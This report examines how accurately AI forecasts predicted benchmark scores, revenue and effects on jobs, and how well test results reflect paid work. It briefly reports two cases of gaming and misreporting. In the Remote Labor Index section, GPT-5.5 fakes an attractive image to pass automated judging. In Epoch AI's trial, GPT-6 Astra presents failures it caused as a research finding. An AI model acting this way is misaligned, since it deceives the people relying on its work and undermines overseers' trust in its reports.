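Some respondents had an advantage in forecasting FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified scores because they answered after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the records to 24% and about 72%. They were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half.

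The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. It describes AI automating its own research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the many measures it predicted numerically had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Their preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%, so a year's worth of predicted progress takes about 16 months. Most of the scenario's non-numerical predictions were on schedule.

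### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey. Her forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, but too low on revenue. On 14 January 2026 she published new predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The best time horizon was then about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, one doubling short of her median, with more than ten months of the year left.

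The forecast was low mainly because it assumed too low a growth rate. Cotra rounded the long-run rate up from slightly under two doublings a year to two. At that rate, five hours becomes 20 in a year, and Cotra then added a little in case growth had sped up.

Cotra later compared the year-end results for three doubling times, and also noticed that the five-hour figure was for Claude Opus 4.5. That model was released on 24 November 2025, so the forecast should have covered another five weeks of growth. The last column of the table includes those weeks.

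| Period used to measure growth | Doubling time | Year-end forecast | With five more weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| From 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Cotra concluded that extending the previous year's trend would probably have produced a better forecast than extending the trend of the previous seven years. Cotra's revised guess for the end of 2026 was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

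With less than a month of the year left, the revised guess looks less accurate than the two faster trend lines. If the week-long tasks that Faisal reported take 40 hours, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the revised guess is too high by a factor of at least 2.5. METR has changed its tasks since January, so both factors are rough.

The ECI supports a similar reading. In January Cotra predicted a best score of 169 points by December, and the record in November was 174. The forecast was five points too low, which corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon and would turn 24 hours into 48.

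### Driverless cars, jobs and company leaders' claims

Driverless cars are the best-known example of overly optimistic forecasts, but some of those forecasts came true late. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, about three years later than Brin had forecast. The service covered only part of the Phoenix area.

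Other predictions failed outright. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have driverless vehicles in commercial ride services by 2021. It had none that year, and in 2022 it stopped funding the company developing them. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's first service started in 2025, with a small number of cars and an employee in each.

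Predictions of rapid job loss are harder to check because many cover long periods. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating which jobs machines could do, not how many would disappear. US employers added about 20 million jobs over the next decade, which counts against reading the estimate as a forecast of mass unemployment. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, a prediction that can't be ruled out until 2030.

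Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected job losses to push public concern about technology sharply higher in 2025. According to Epoch AI, that has not really happened.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks 11 prominent predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted four of them as misses, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists. The other three misses were predictions by company leaders, and were wrong to different degrees.

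Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). The prediction therefore came true at Anthropic no more than about a year late, but it remains unproven for programmers everywhere. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 and noticeably change what companies produce. Judging by Anthropic's code, this has also come true late, at least in AI companies.

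Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was less accurate. METR's assessment of Anthropic showed that AI still needed people for the most important parts of AI training in October 2026.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, followed by AI experts. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. Someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well, and Amodei's claim about code only just fits that range. Todd's assessment of company leaders is more favourable than the ledger's, partly because the ledger counts a late success as a miss. A one-year delay may not matter much to a college whose new students graduate in 2030, but an employer could lose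 a whole intake of trainees because of it.

### Why tests and deployment surprise people in different directions

Only one developer has to succeed for a benchmark record to be broken. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of a breakthrough this year, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A forecaster who bases a prediction on a typical developer's chances will therefore underestimate progress.

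A driverless taxi service needs reliable cars, permission from regulators, affordable insurance and willing passengers. If each of these has an independent 80% chance of being ready by a certain date, the chance that all four will be ready is only 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A forecaster who looks mainly at the cars will therefore overestimate the chance that the service is running by then.

Forecasters in the same tournament underestimated AI scores but overestimated progress in clean technology, which also has to be built and paid for. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the machines captured 0.01 million.

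AI revenue is an exception, because forecasters underestimated it even though it depends on customers. AI companies can sell chatbots and programming tools to people who already own computers, without waiting for new vehicles or permits. So a college should be wary of assuming that every use of AI will spread as slowly as driverless cars. But revenue doesn't measure how well AI does a job, and when Naam compared forecasts with company data, he found a large gap on real work.

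Forecasters also underestimated test scores because they extended old trends. This was Cotra's main problem, and it may have affected the MATH forecast too. The researchers who released MATH found that accuracy rose very slowly as systems got larger, and they expected that real progress would need new methods. Anyone who extended that trend would have forecast a low score. The reasoning was sound, but new methods arrived within 18 months.

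Forecasters may also stay too close to the last number they saw. A participant in Steinhardt's contest commented on *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that Hypermind displayed the current scores, which probably lowered the forecasts of less informed participants. The AI Digest survey gave people a revenue figure that relied on OpenAI's numbers from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at $6.4 billion. The starting figure explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple and would have forecast at most $19.2 billion even from the right starting point.

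Researchers tend to ask forecasters about tests that look hard, and on a hard test a forecast has much more room to be too low than too high. The record on MATH was 6.9% and a record can't fall, so a forecast of 12.7% could be at most about 6 points too high but up to 87 points too low. The survey for 2025 included SWE-bench Verified, on which o3 had already raised the record to about 72%, and the forecasts for that test were too high.

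The choice of which old forecasts to discuss can also create bias. The ledger deliberately collects the boldest claims, and bold claims about technology often predict advances too soon. Researchers who want to show that AI moves faster than expected have good reason to cite the MATH example. Complete lists of questions give a more balanced picture. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed all 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, out of 111 it had commissioned on Metaculus. It found no overall bias, although the forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and the number of research papers.

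Forecasters who predict AI capabilities well may still be wrong about AI's effects on society. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021. Kokotajlo's technical predictions mostly held up, including the shift from chatbots to agents, but most of his political and cultural ones did not. Forecasters can predict test scores by extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart while the trend lasts, but they have no comparable line for predicting a change in the law.

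### Should planners raise the next forecast to allow for past errors?

Suppose the best time horizon is 40 hours and has doubled every four months for the past year. If this trend continues, it will be 320 hours a year from now. A forecaster whose earlier predictions were half the true value might double that forecast to 640 hours. The table compares both forecasts with three possible futures.

| Doubling time over the next year | Actual horizon | Forecast of 320 hours | Forecast of 640 hours |
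|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (faster growth) | 640 hours | half the true value | correct |
| 4 months (no change) | 320 hours | correct | 2 times too high |
| 12 months (slower growth) | 80 hours | 4 times too high | 8 times too high |

Raising the forecast to correct for past errors helps only if growth speeds up again. If growth slows, the trend line is already too high, and raising it doubles the error. Forecasters can't see this risk in their past errors, which they made while growth was speeding up. The correction therefore does the most harm when growth slows, which is the case that worries a college deciding whether to cut places.

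Doubling a forecast because earlier ones were too low can also count the same acceleration twice. The earlier predictions may have been low because they used an old growth rate, as Cotra's did, and a forecaster who has switched to the newer rate has already corrected that mistake.

Relying on the newest results is also risky, because they can change a forecast quickly in either direction. In 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, moved its forecast later because progress that year had not been unusually fast. By early 2026, several new systems had beaten the expectations expressed on the same blog, according to its post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI to replace an AI company's human programmers moved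 from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Ge and colleagues' early plateau date also depended mostly on the newest systems.

Past errors justify wider ranges. Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too low by a factor of about 1.7 after one year. If the growth rate stayed off by that much for the four years of a degree, the forecast would be off by a factor of about 8. The range should extend in both directions, since neither *AI 2027* nor Cotra's revised guess was too low.

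Planners can also combine many people's forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear evidence that the median was more accurate than extending current trends. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, for which trend lines work well, so this result provides little evidence about how to forecast a change in trend.

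*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent contests on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with organisers tracking who does best and giving their forecasts more weight. An employer planning next year's hiring could use the results directly. A college planning for 2030 would have to assume that people who predict the next two years well can also predict that far ahead, and there is little evidence for that. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with what people believed about risks over the rest of the century.

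## How well do test scores predict performance at paid work?

Test scores show fairly well whether AI is getting better at paid work, but they are a poor guide to how much of that work it can already do. In METR's tests, the best AI systems can finish week-long software tasks. Yet in mid-2026 the best result on a test of real freelance projects was 15.8%. On short written tasks, experienced workers accepted most of what AI produced. A college that wants to know what employers will still pay its graduates to do would get a different answer from each test.

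### Why an eight-hour horizon is not a day's work

METR timed newcomers, who probably take longer than people who do the same work every day. Suppose a repair takes a newcomer eight hours, six to learn how the program works and two to fix it. The programmer who wrote the program needs only the two hours, so an AI system that does the repair saves that programmer two hours, not eight.

METR's tasks are mostly in software and are less messy than most paid work. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks, and their results also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A program can pass every test and still be too badly organised for colleagues to maintain.

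The time horizon can also make AI look less useful than it is. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Many jobs consist mainly of short, separate cases, so an AI system with a one-hour horizon might handle much of the work in, for example, an insurance claims office, if it were reliable enough and had the right information.

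### The MIT study of occupational tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech, covers a wider range of work. It starts from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. The researchers used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. They then used GPT-5 to write examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to do the work.

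Forty-one AI systems, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words. US workers with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation confirmed that each example task was realistic, then rated five answers to it without knowing that AI had written them. They used a nine-point scale, on which a 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data because of quality problems, which left 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks.

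Workers rated 60% of the answers usable without edits. They thought 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's and 27% were better. The share of usable answers ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks with a substantial written part. It was 55.6% in computing and mathematics and 63.9% in office support.

Task length had little effect on success. A tenfold increase in length would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's data in the same way, the effect of length was four times as large, so the same increase would lower a 60% success rate to about 34%.

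Newer systems improved on older ones by about the same amount at every task length. Larger systems outperformed smaller ones most on short tasks and only modestly on long ones. If this pattern holds, building larger systems won't improve performance on long tasks much unless developers also find better training methods.

### How fast did the success rate grow?

The best systems' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At this pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length.

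The same data give a doubling time of 2.7 months for the length of task that AI can complete at a fixed success rate. That is faster than METR's recent trend, even though the failure rate takes over two years to halve. The doubling time is short because success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by about two percentage points, so a two-point improvement is enough to double the length of task that AI can complete. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate. A planner who saw only the 2.7-month figure would badly overestimate how quickly this kind of work was changing.

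Mertens and colleagues project the success rate by assuming that the odds of success grow by the same factor each year. A 70% success rate means odds of 7 to 3. The reported rise from 60% to 70% implies that the odds grow about 1.4-fold a year, which would bring the success rate to roughly 92% by early 2030. Their own projection for 2030 is 88 to 97%, depending on task length. For work at least as good as an average worker's, they project 85 to 96%, and near-perfect results at that standard might come by 2035.

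The researchers treat these figures as an upper bound, because computing power or new ideas could become harder to add. If the growth rate had halved in late 2025, the 92% success rate would drop to about 84%, doubling the failure rate from 8% to about 16%.

### How much warning would workers get?

Mertens and colleagues call progress a crashing wave when AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, success improves gradually on tasks of every length.

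The difference matters to anyone who has to plan years ahead. If AI now succeeds at an eight-hour task 20% of the time, the time-horizon formula with β = 1 puts success at 80% once the horizon has risen from 2 hours to 32, which is four doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes 16 months, less than half of a degree course. At the pace in the MIT study, the odds of success rise 1.4-fold a year, so the 16-fold rise needed would take about eight years. In that time, a college could notice the change, revise its courses and see a whole class graduate from them before success reached 80%.

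If AI improves gradually across many tasks at once, workers who moved from one kind of written task to another would find it improving there too. A gradual rise in the success rate can still cause a sudden change in employment if many employers are waiting for the same level of quality before they hand a task over to AI.

The evidence for a tide has weak points. If workers misjudge how long tasks take, their errors flatten the slope, although Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's data. Careless ratings would also flatten it, because someone who approves nearly everything makes long and short tasks look equally easy. Finally, a tenth of the ratings were for tasks that take 25 hours or more, and it is hard to judge from text limited to 700 words whether AI has done three days' work.

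The design also leaves out much of what makes a job difficult, because AI didn't have to find information, open files, use software or ask anyone a question. The study covers only systems released up to August 2025. Murray's *How will AI automation hit* quotes Mertens as warning that a success rate is not the share of tasks that AI can or should take over today.

### Tests that resemble paid work

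Three newer benchmarks ask for finished work of the kind a client or manager might order. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared them in February 2026:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Design, video, audio and other multimedia work |
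| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them hard for AI | Freelancers had done them for paying clients |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The best score on GDPval, 74%, was more than twice the best on APEX-Agents, even though GDPval's tasks take people over three times as long. One reason is that GDPval supplies only the files needed for the task, while APEX-Agents mixes them with duplicates and material from unrelated projects. The scoring also differs. On GDPval, experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and they rated the AI's work better in 60% of cases and equal in 14%. On APEX-Agents, an AI system checks each answer against a list of required facts.

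GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use nearly the same standard of success, which is that AI's work must be at least as good as a professional's. In the same month, the best systems scored 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Most of the gap probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval tasks mainly involve producing documents and spreadsheets, while a typical Remote Labor Index project is a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations. Neither benchmark lets AI ask the client what they want.

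Results on the Remote Labor Index have improved quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard when the benchmark came out. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects. Part of the rise comes from giving the newer systems up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised their drafts. But under similar conditions GPT-5.5 completed only 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%, so the choice of system also matters. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the others', because it costs more to run.

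The score may already be out of date, because this kind of work depends heavily on operating graphical software, and AI systems appear to have improved at that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations in which the GPT-6 Astra system scored 72.6% on a newer version of the computer-use test OSWorld, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half the time.

On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took humans longer, so the Center for AI Safety decided that a time horizon would make no sense there. AI took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but it failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. This result agrees with the flat slope in the MIT study and comes from complete projects rather than short answers.

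The benchmark's developers also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. They tuned it on older systems, whose combined success rate was 3.3%, and then applied it to newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. A judge would have to open the model to notice. Capability curves that rely on automatic scoring could therefore overstate progress on such work, and the error could grow as AI gets better at producing things that look right.

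### Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's tasks

Epoch AI has tested AI on work that its own employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade a person's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes the first round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would hand over a task only if AI met 100% of the requirements, and it would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

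A busy manager could miss the kinds of mistakes the AI systems made. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on how much text the tested systems could produce that 22% of runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the systems. Fable 5.1, asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style, included so much information that the chart communicated nothing clearly. AI generally did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks.

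In November, Epoch AI tested six systems, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two systems tied for first on Epoch's own capability index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an employee.

Failures like these can hide progress. Epoch AI had already removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that step. If testers remove each task once AI can do it, AI will always fall short on the tasks that remain. The number of tasks removed would then be a better measure of change than the average score. The trial also covers only one small research organisation, whose employees wrote the standards.

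### What OpenAI's researchers hand over to AI

The evidence closest to everyday employment comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks the tasks that the company's researchers give to AI agents. The first two rows of the table show the estimated share of these tasks that agents completed without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are rough estimates from a time-horizon curve drawn through both figures, using three and six hours as the approximate midpoints of the two task groups.

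| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success (calculated) | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Task length at 80% success (calculated) | about 13 minutes | about 17 minutes |

Length matters much more here than in the MIT study. In October, doubling task length lowered success by 11 percentage points, compared with about two points for the MIT tasks. This supports one of the explanations Mertens and colleagues give for their disagreement with METR, that the two studied different kinds of work. AI may improve abruptly at software and AI research but gradually at most written work. If so, a software engineering degree would need to change faster than a business degree.

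An average success rate can also be very different from the rates for particular kinds of work within one company. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished AI systems.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure improvement in the AI alone. They may have learned which tasks to delegate, which would overstate the improvement, and may also have started to delegate harder ones, which would understate it. The charts in an earlier OpenAI report, covering January to July, also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, as The Rundown AI notes. In that report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net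 Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

Agents can be valuable even though they fail more than half the time. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. Respondents also complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They can presumably tolerate many failures because they know the work well enough to notice a bad result and try again, which a beginner may not be able to do.

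### Are METR's horizons far too long for real work?

In his November 2026 essay, Naam argues that the well-known charts give a badly misleading picture of what AI can do at work. He compares time horizons, meaning the length of task a system can complete with 80% success. For the same systems, the horizons he estimates from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. The horizons forecast in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as those on either company's tasks. Naam argues that the gap is widening, and that it exists because benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark, which excludes most of the messy parts of real work.

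Naam's largest ratios depend on an estimate that looks too high. He puts the best system's 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying real task lengths of about 12 and 9 minutes. But METR's 80% estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May was 3.1 hours. If the horizon then doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been about 6½ hours on 1 September, a quarter of Naam's number. Dividing that by 12 minutes gives a ratio of about 32, which is still a very large gap and is close to his figure for matching systems.

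The tasks aren't comparable either. OpenAI estimates how long a person would need, and if it assumes someone who already knows the code, its times will be shorter than METR's for the same work. In the example of the eight-hour repair, the times differed by a factor of four. Some delegated tasks may also be impossible because the instructions are unclear or something outside the agent's control is broken. Naam discusses this objection, and impossible tasks have a particularly strong effect at 80% success.

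Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two hours, and 15% of real tasks are impossible whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. By the time-horizon formula with β = 1, it can do that only on tasks of up to half an hour. The 80% horizon therefore falls by a factor of four, while the 50% horizon falls only from eight hours to about five and a half. Together with the factor of four for familiarity, this would reduce a 32-fold gap to a twofold one. Both factors are invented, and nobody has published measurements of either.

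The success level also determines how slow progress looks. In the calculation from OpenAI's figures, task length at 80% success barely grew between March and October, which fits Naam's claim. At 50% success, it grew about 2.6-fold, doubling roughly every five months. METR's trend of doubling every 3.6 months would have given nearly fourfold growth over the same period, so the gap also widened at 50%, but much less than at 80%. The 80% figures are less certain because they lie far outside the two groups of tasks in the calculation.

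Naam is right that an employer shouldn't read METR's chart as a list of tasks to hand over to AI. An employer who did would expect AI to work alone for days on tasks where OpenAI's own researchers often have to step in after hours or less. His evidence gives much weaker support for a forecast of slow progress, because it covers only a few months at two companies and mostly concerns the highest success levels. It also includes little or nothing from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data.

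### Why small gains near 100% matter

Suppose a payroll job has ten steps that must all be right, and AI gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, AI gets the whole job right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, this rises to about 90% (0.99¹⁰).

| Success on each step | Success on all ten | Failed jobs in every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 40 |
| 97.5% | 78% | 22 |
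| 99% | 90% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1 |

The improvement from 95% to 99% would look like progress levelling off on a benchmark of single steps, but it cuts the employer's failed jobs by three quarters. If each failure takes two hours to fix, the time spent on corrections falls from 80 hours per 100 jobs to 20. Someone must still check all 100 jobs to find the bad ones, and the time spent checking may not fall until the employer trusts AI enough to check only a sample.

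Errors are rarely independent, and AI can sometimes correct its own. If automatic checks catch half of the errors and AI fixes them, the success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and a ten-step job succeeds 78% of the time. Employers can therefore make AI more reliable by redesigning the work, even if its capability stops rising.

Estimates of how long AI will take to go from a 95% to a 99% success rate depend on which evidence a planner uses. That improvement multiplies the odds of success by about five. It would take nearly five years at the 1.4-fold yearly growth in odds in the MIT study, but 11 months at the pace on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, where the odds almost tripled in seven months. Both estimates assume that the odds keep growing at the same rate as success approaches 100%, but rare errors may be harder to remove than common ones.

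METR doesn't publish time horizons at 99% success, although these would be especially useful to employers. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher success levels to resemble those at 50% and 80%, but OpenAI's figures suggest that the trends at different levels can diverge in everyday work.

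## Could the effect on jobs level off while AI keeps improving?

AI's effect on jobs could level off while AI keeps improving. Smarter software may run out of physical work that it can improve, and employers may need years to reorganise around the AI they already have. So far, the clearest sign of an effect in the United States is weaker hiring of people in their early twenties for the occupations most exposed to AI. Overall unemployment was only 4.2% in September 2026, after years of rapid AI improvement, so low unemployment doesn't show that AI has stopped improving. Jobs would also keep changing if AI did stop improving.

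### How intelligence could run short of things to do

A delivery company with ten vans can use AI to plan better routes. The first improvements may save hours of driving a day, but even with perfect routes, ten vans can make only so many deliveries. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply this idea to the whole economy and call it intelligence saturation.

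They divide the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers tasks that people can do remotely, such as drafting a contract or writing code. The physical sector covers tasks that someone or something must do on the spot, so it includes surgery, classroom teaching and arguing in court as well as manual work. Each sector uses labour and its own kind of capital, which is AI in the intelligence sector and machines and buildings in the physical sector. The outputs of the two sectors, I and P, combine into total output Y:

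Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the physical sector, and ρ sets how easily one sector's output can replace the other's. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution:

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

The elasticity σ measures how far buyers shift towards whichever input has become cheaper. If σ is 0.6 and intelligence becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical output, buyers raise the ratio of intelligence to physical output by about 0.6%. Economists call the formula for Y a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, because σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. The sectors are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

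With equal weights and ρ = −1, which makes σ one half, the formula simplifies to

Y = 2 / (1/P + 1/I)

If physical output (P) and intelligence (I) are both 1, total output is 1. With P held at 1, doubling I raises total output to 1.33, and no increase in I can raise it above 2. The table compares this case with Kording and Marinescu's baseline and with a case in which the sectors are substitutes. P is 1 in all three cases.

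| Intelligence output | Equal weights, σ = 0.5 | Baseline: τ = 0.2, σ = 0.6 | Substitutes: τ = 0.2, σ = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 8.7 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 10.5 | 487 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 11.2 | none |

In the baseline, the first tenfold increase in intelligence more than quadruples output, while the third raises it by only about a fifth. But the ceiling on output is 11 times the starting level, so an economy could change enormously before any saturation became noticeable. The ceiling depends heavily on τ, whose value Kording and Marinescu chose for illustration. They also had no direct measurement of σ, so they used an estimate of how easily US manufacturers replace labour with capital.

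Holding physical output fixed is a simplification, but price trends give it some support. According to Kording and Marinescu, the price of using AI for a given task halves roughly every six months. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving every 13 years. If AI could design and run much cheaper robots, physical output would also grow and the ceiling would rise.

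Two findings have been offered as evidence that the effect could level off. Computers and the internet never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, and in a late-2024 survey, generative AI saved about 1.4% of working time across the US workforce. Slow adoption would explain these small effects just as well, and the AI systems of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

### Why wages could rise and then fall

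In the model, AI can affect wages by taking over tasks from people or by making the remaining workers more productive. People who lose tasks in the intelligence sector move to the physical sector, where the extra competition for work pushes wages down. Meanwhile, cheap intelligence raises total output, which pushes wages up. Under the baseline assumptions, Kording and Marinescu's wage equation reduces to

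wage ∝ (Y / β)^(1 − ρ)

where β is the share of workers in the physical sector. Wages rise if output grows by a larger percentage than β does. Suppose AI takes over another group of tasks and output rises by 5%. If the physical sector's share of workers goes from 40% to 41%, wages rise by about 4%. If it goes from 40% to 44%, they fall by about 7%.

With the model's baseline values and fixed amounts of AI and machinery, wages peak when AI does about 30% of intelligence tasks. They are then about a third higher than with no automation. At full automation, they are a fifth below the peak and only slightly above their starting level. Kording and Marinescu estimate very roughly that computers had taken over 14% of these tasks by 2018, so the economy might still be at the stage where more automation raises wages.

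This rise and fall isn't a forecast, because the researchers picked two of the weights to illustrate it. Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumption | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| The sectors are stronger complements (σ = 0.5) | They end above their starting level |
| The sectors are closer to being substitutes (σ = 0.9) | They gain more early on, then end far below their starting level |
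| The physical sector has more weight (τ = 0.35) | They rise throughout |
| The economy has twice as much physical capital | They rise faster and reach a higher peak |
| The amount of AI doubles every six months while automation takes five years | They rise quickly, then level off |
| The amount of AI doubles every two years and the sectors are substitutes (σ = 1.33) | They fall before full automation, then slowly rise without limit |

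The choice of σ matters a great deal in the two sets of results with growing AI. Strong complements protect wages while AI is taking over tasks but limit how far wages can rise afterwards. Substitutes protect wages less during that period but let them rise further afterwards.

Saturation limits output and wages, but it doesn't protect office jobs. In the baseline solution, the physical sector employs less than a fifth of workers at the start and all of them at the end. The effect on jobs levels off only because every worker has left the intelligence sector. Software engineering belongs almost entirely to that sector, so a ceiling on total output is little reassurance to a college. Its graduates would do better if some intelligence tasks stayed hard to automate or if employers created new ones, and the model can represent both. But it leaves out the cost of changing occupation, so workers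 in the model can move from programming to nursing immediately.

### Why employers take years to adopt AI

Before an insurer can let AI handle its claims, it has to connect the system to its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes, train its staff and check the results for long enough to trust them. Kording and Marinescu expect such obstacles to make the transition slower than AI's abilities alone would suggest. They cite a 2025 report that found 40% of firms had deployed general-purpose chatbots but only 5% had deployed AI tools built for their own business.

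AI can also take over a task without taking over the job. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* revisits Geoffrey Hinton's advice from ten years ago to stop training radiologists. The United States now has more than 500 approved AI products for medical imaging, but it also has a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is, tell other doctors what they found and sign the report. An ageing population also needs more scans, so demand for radiologists grew while AI took over parts of their work.

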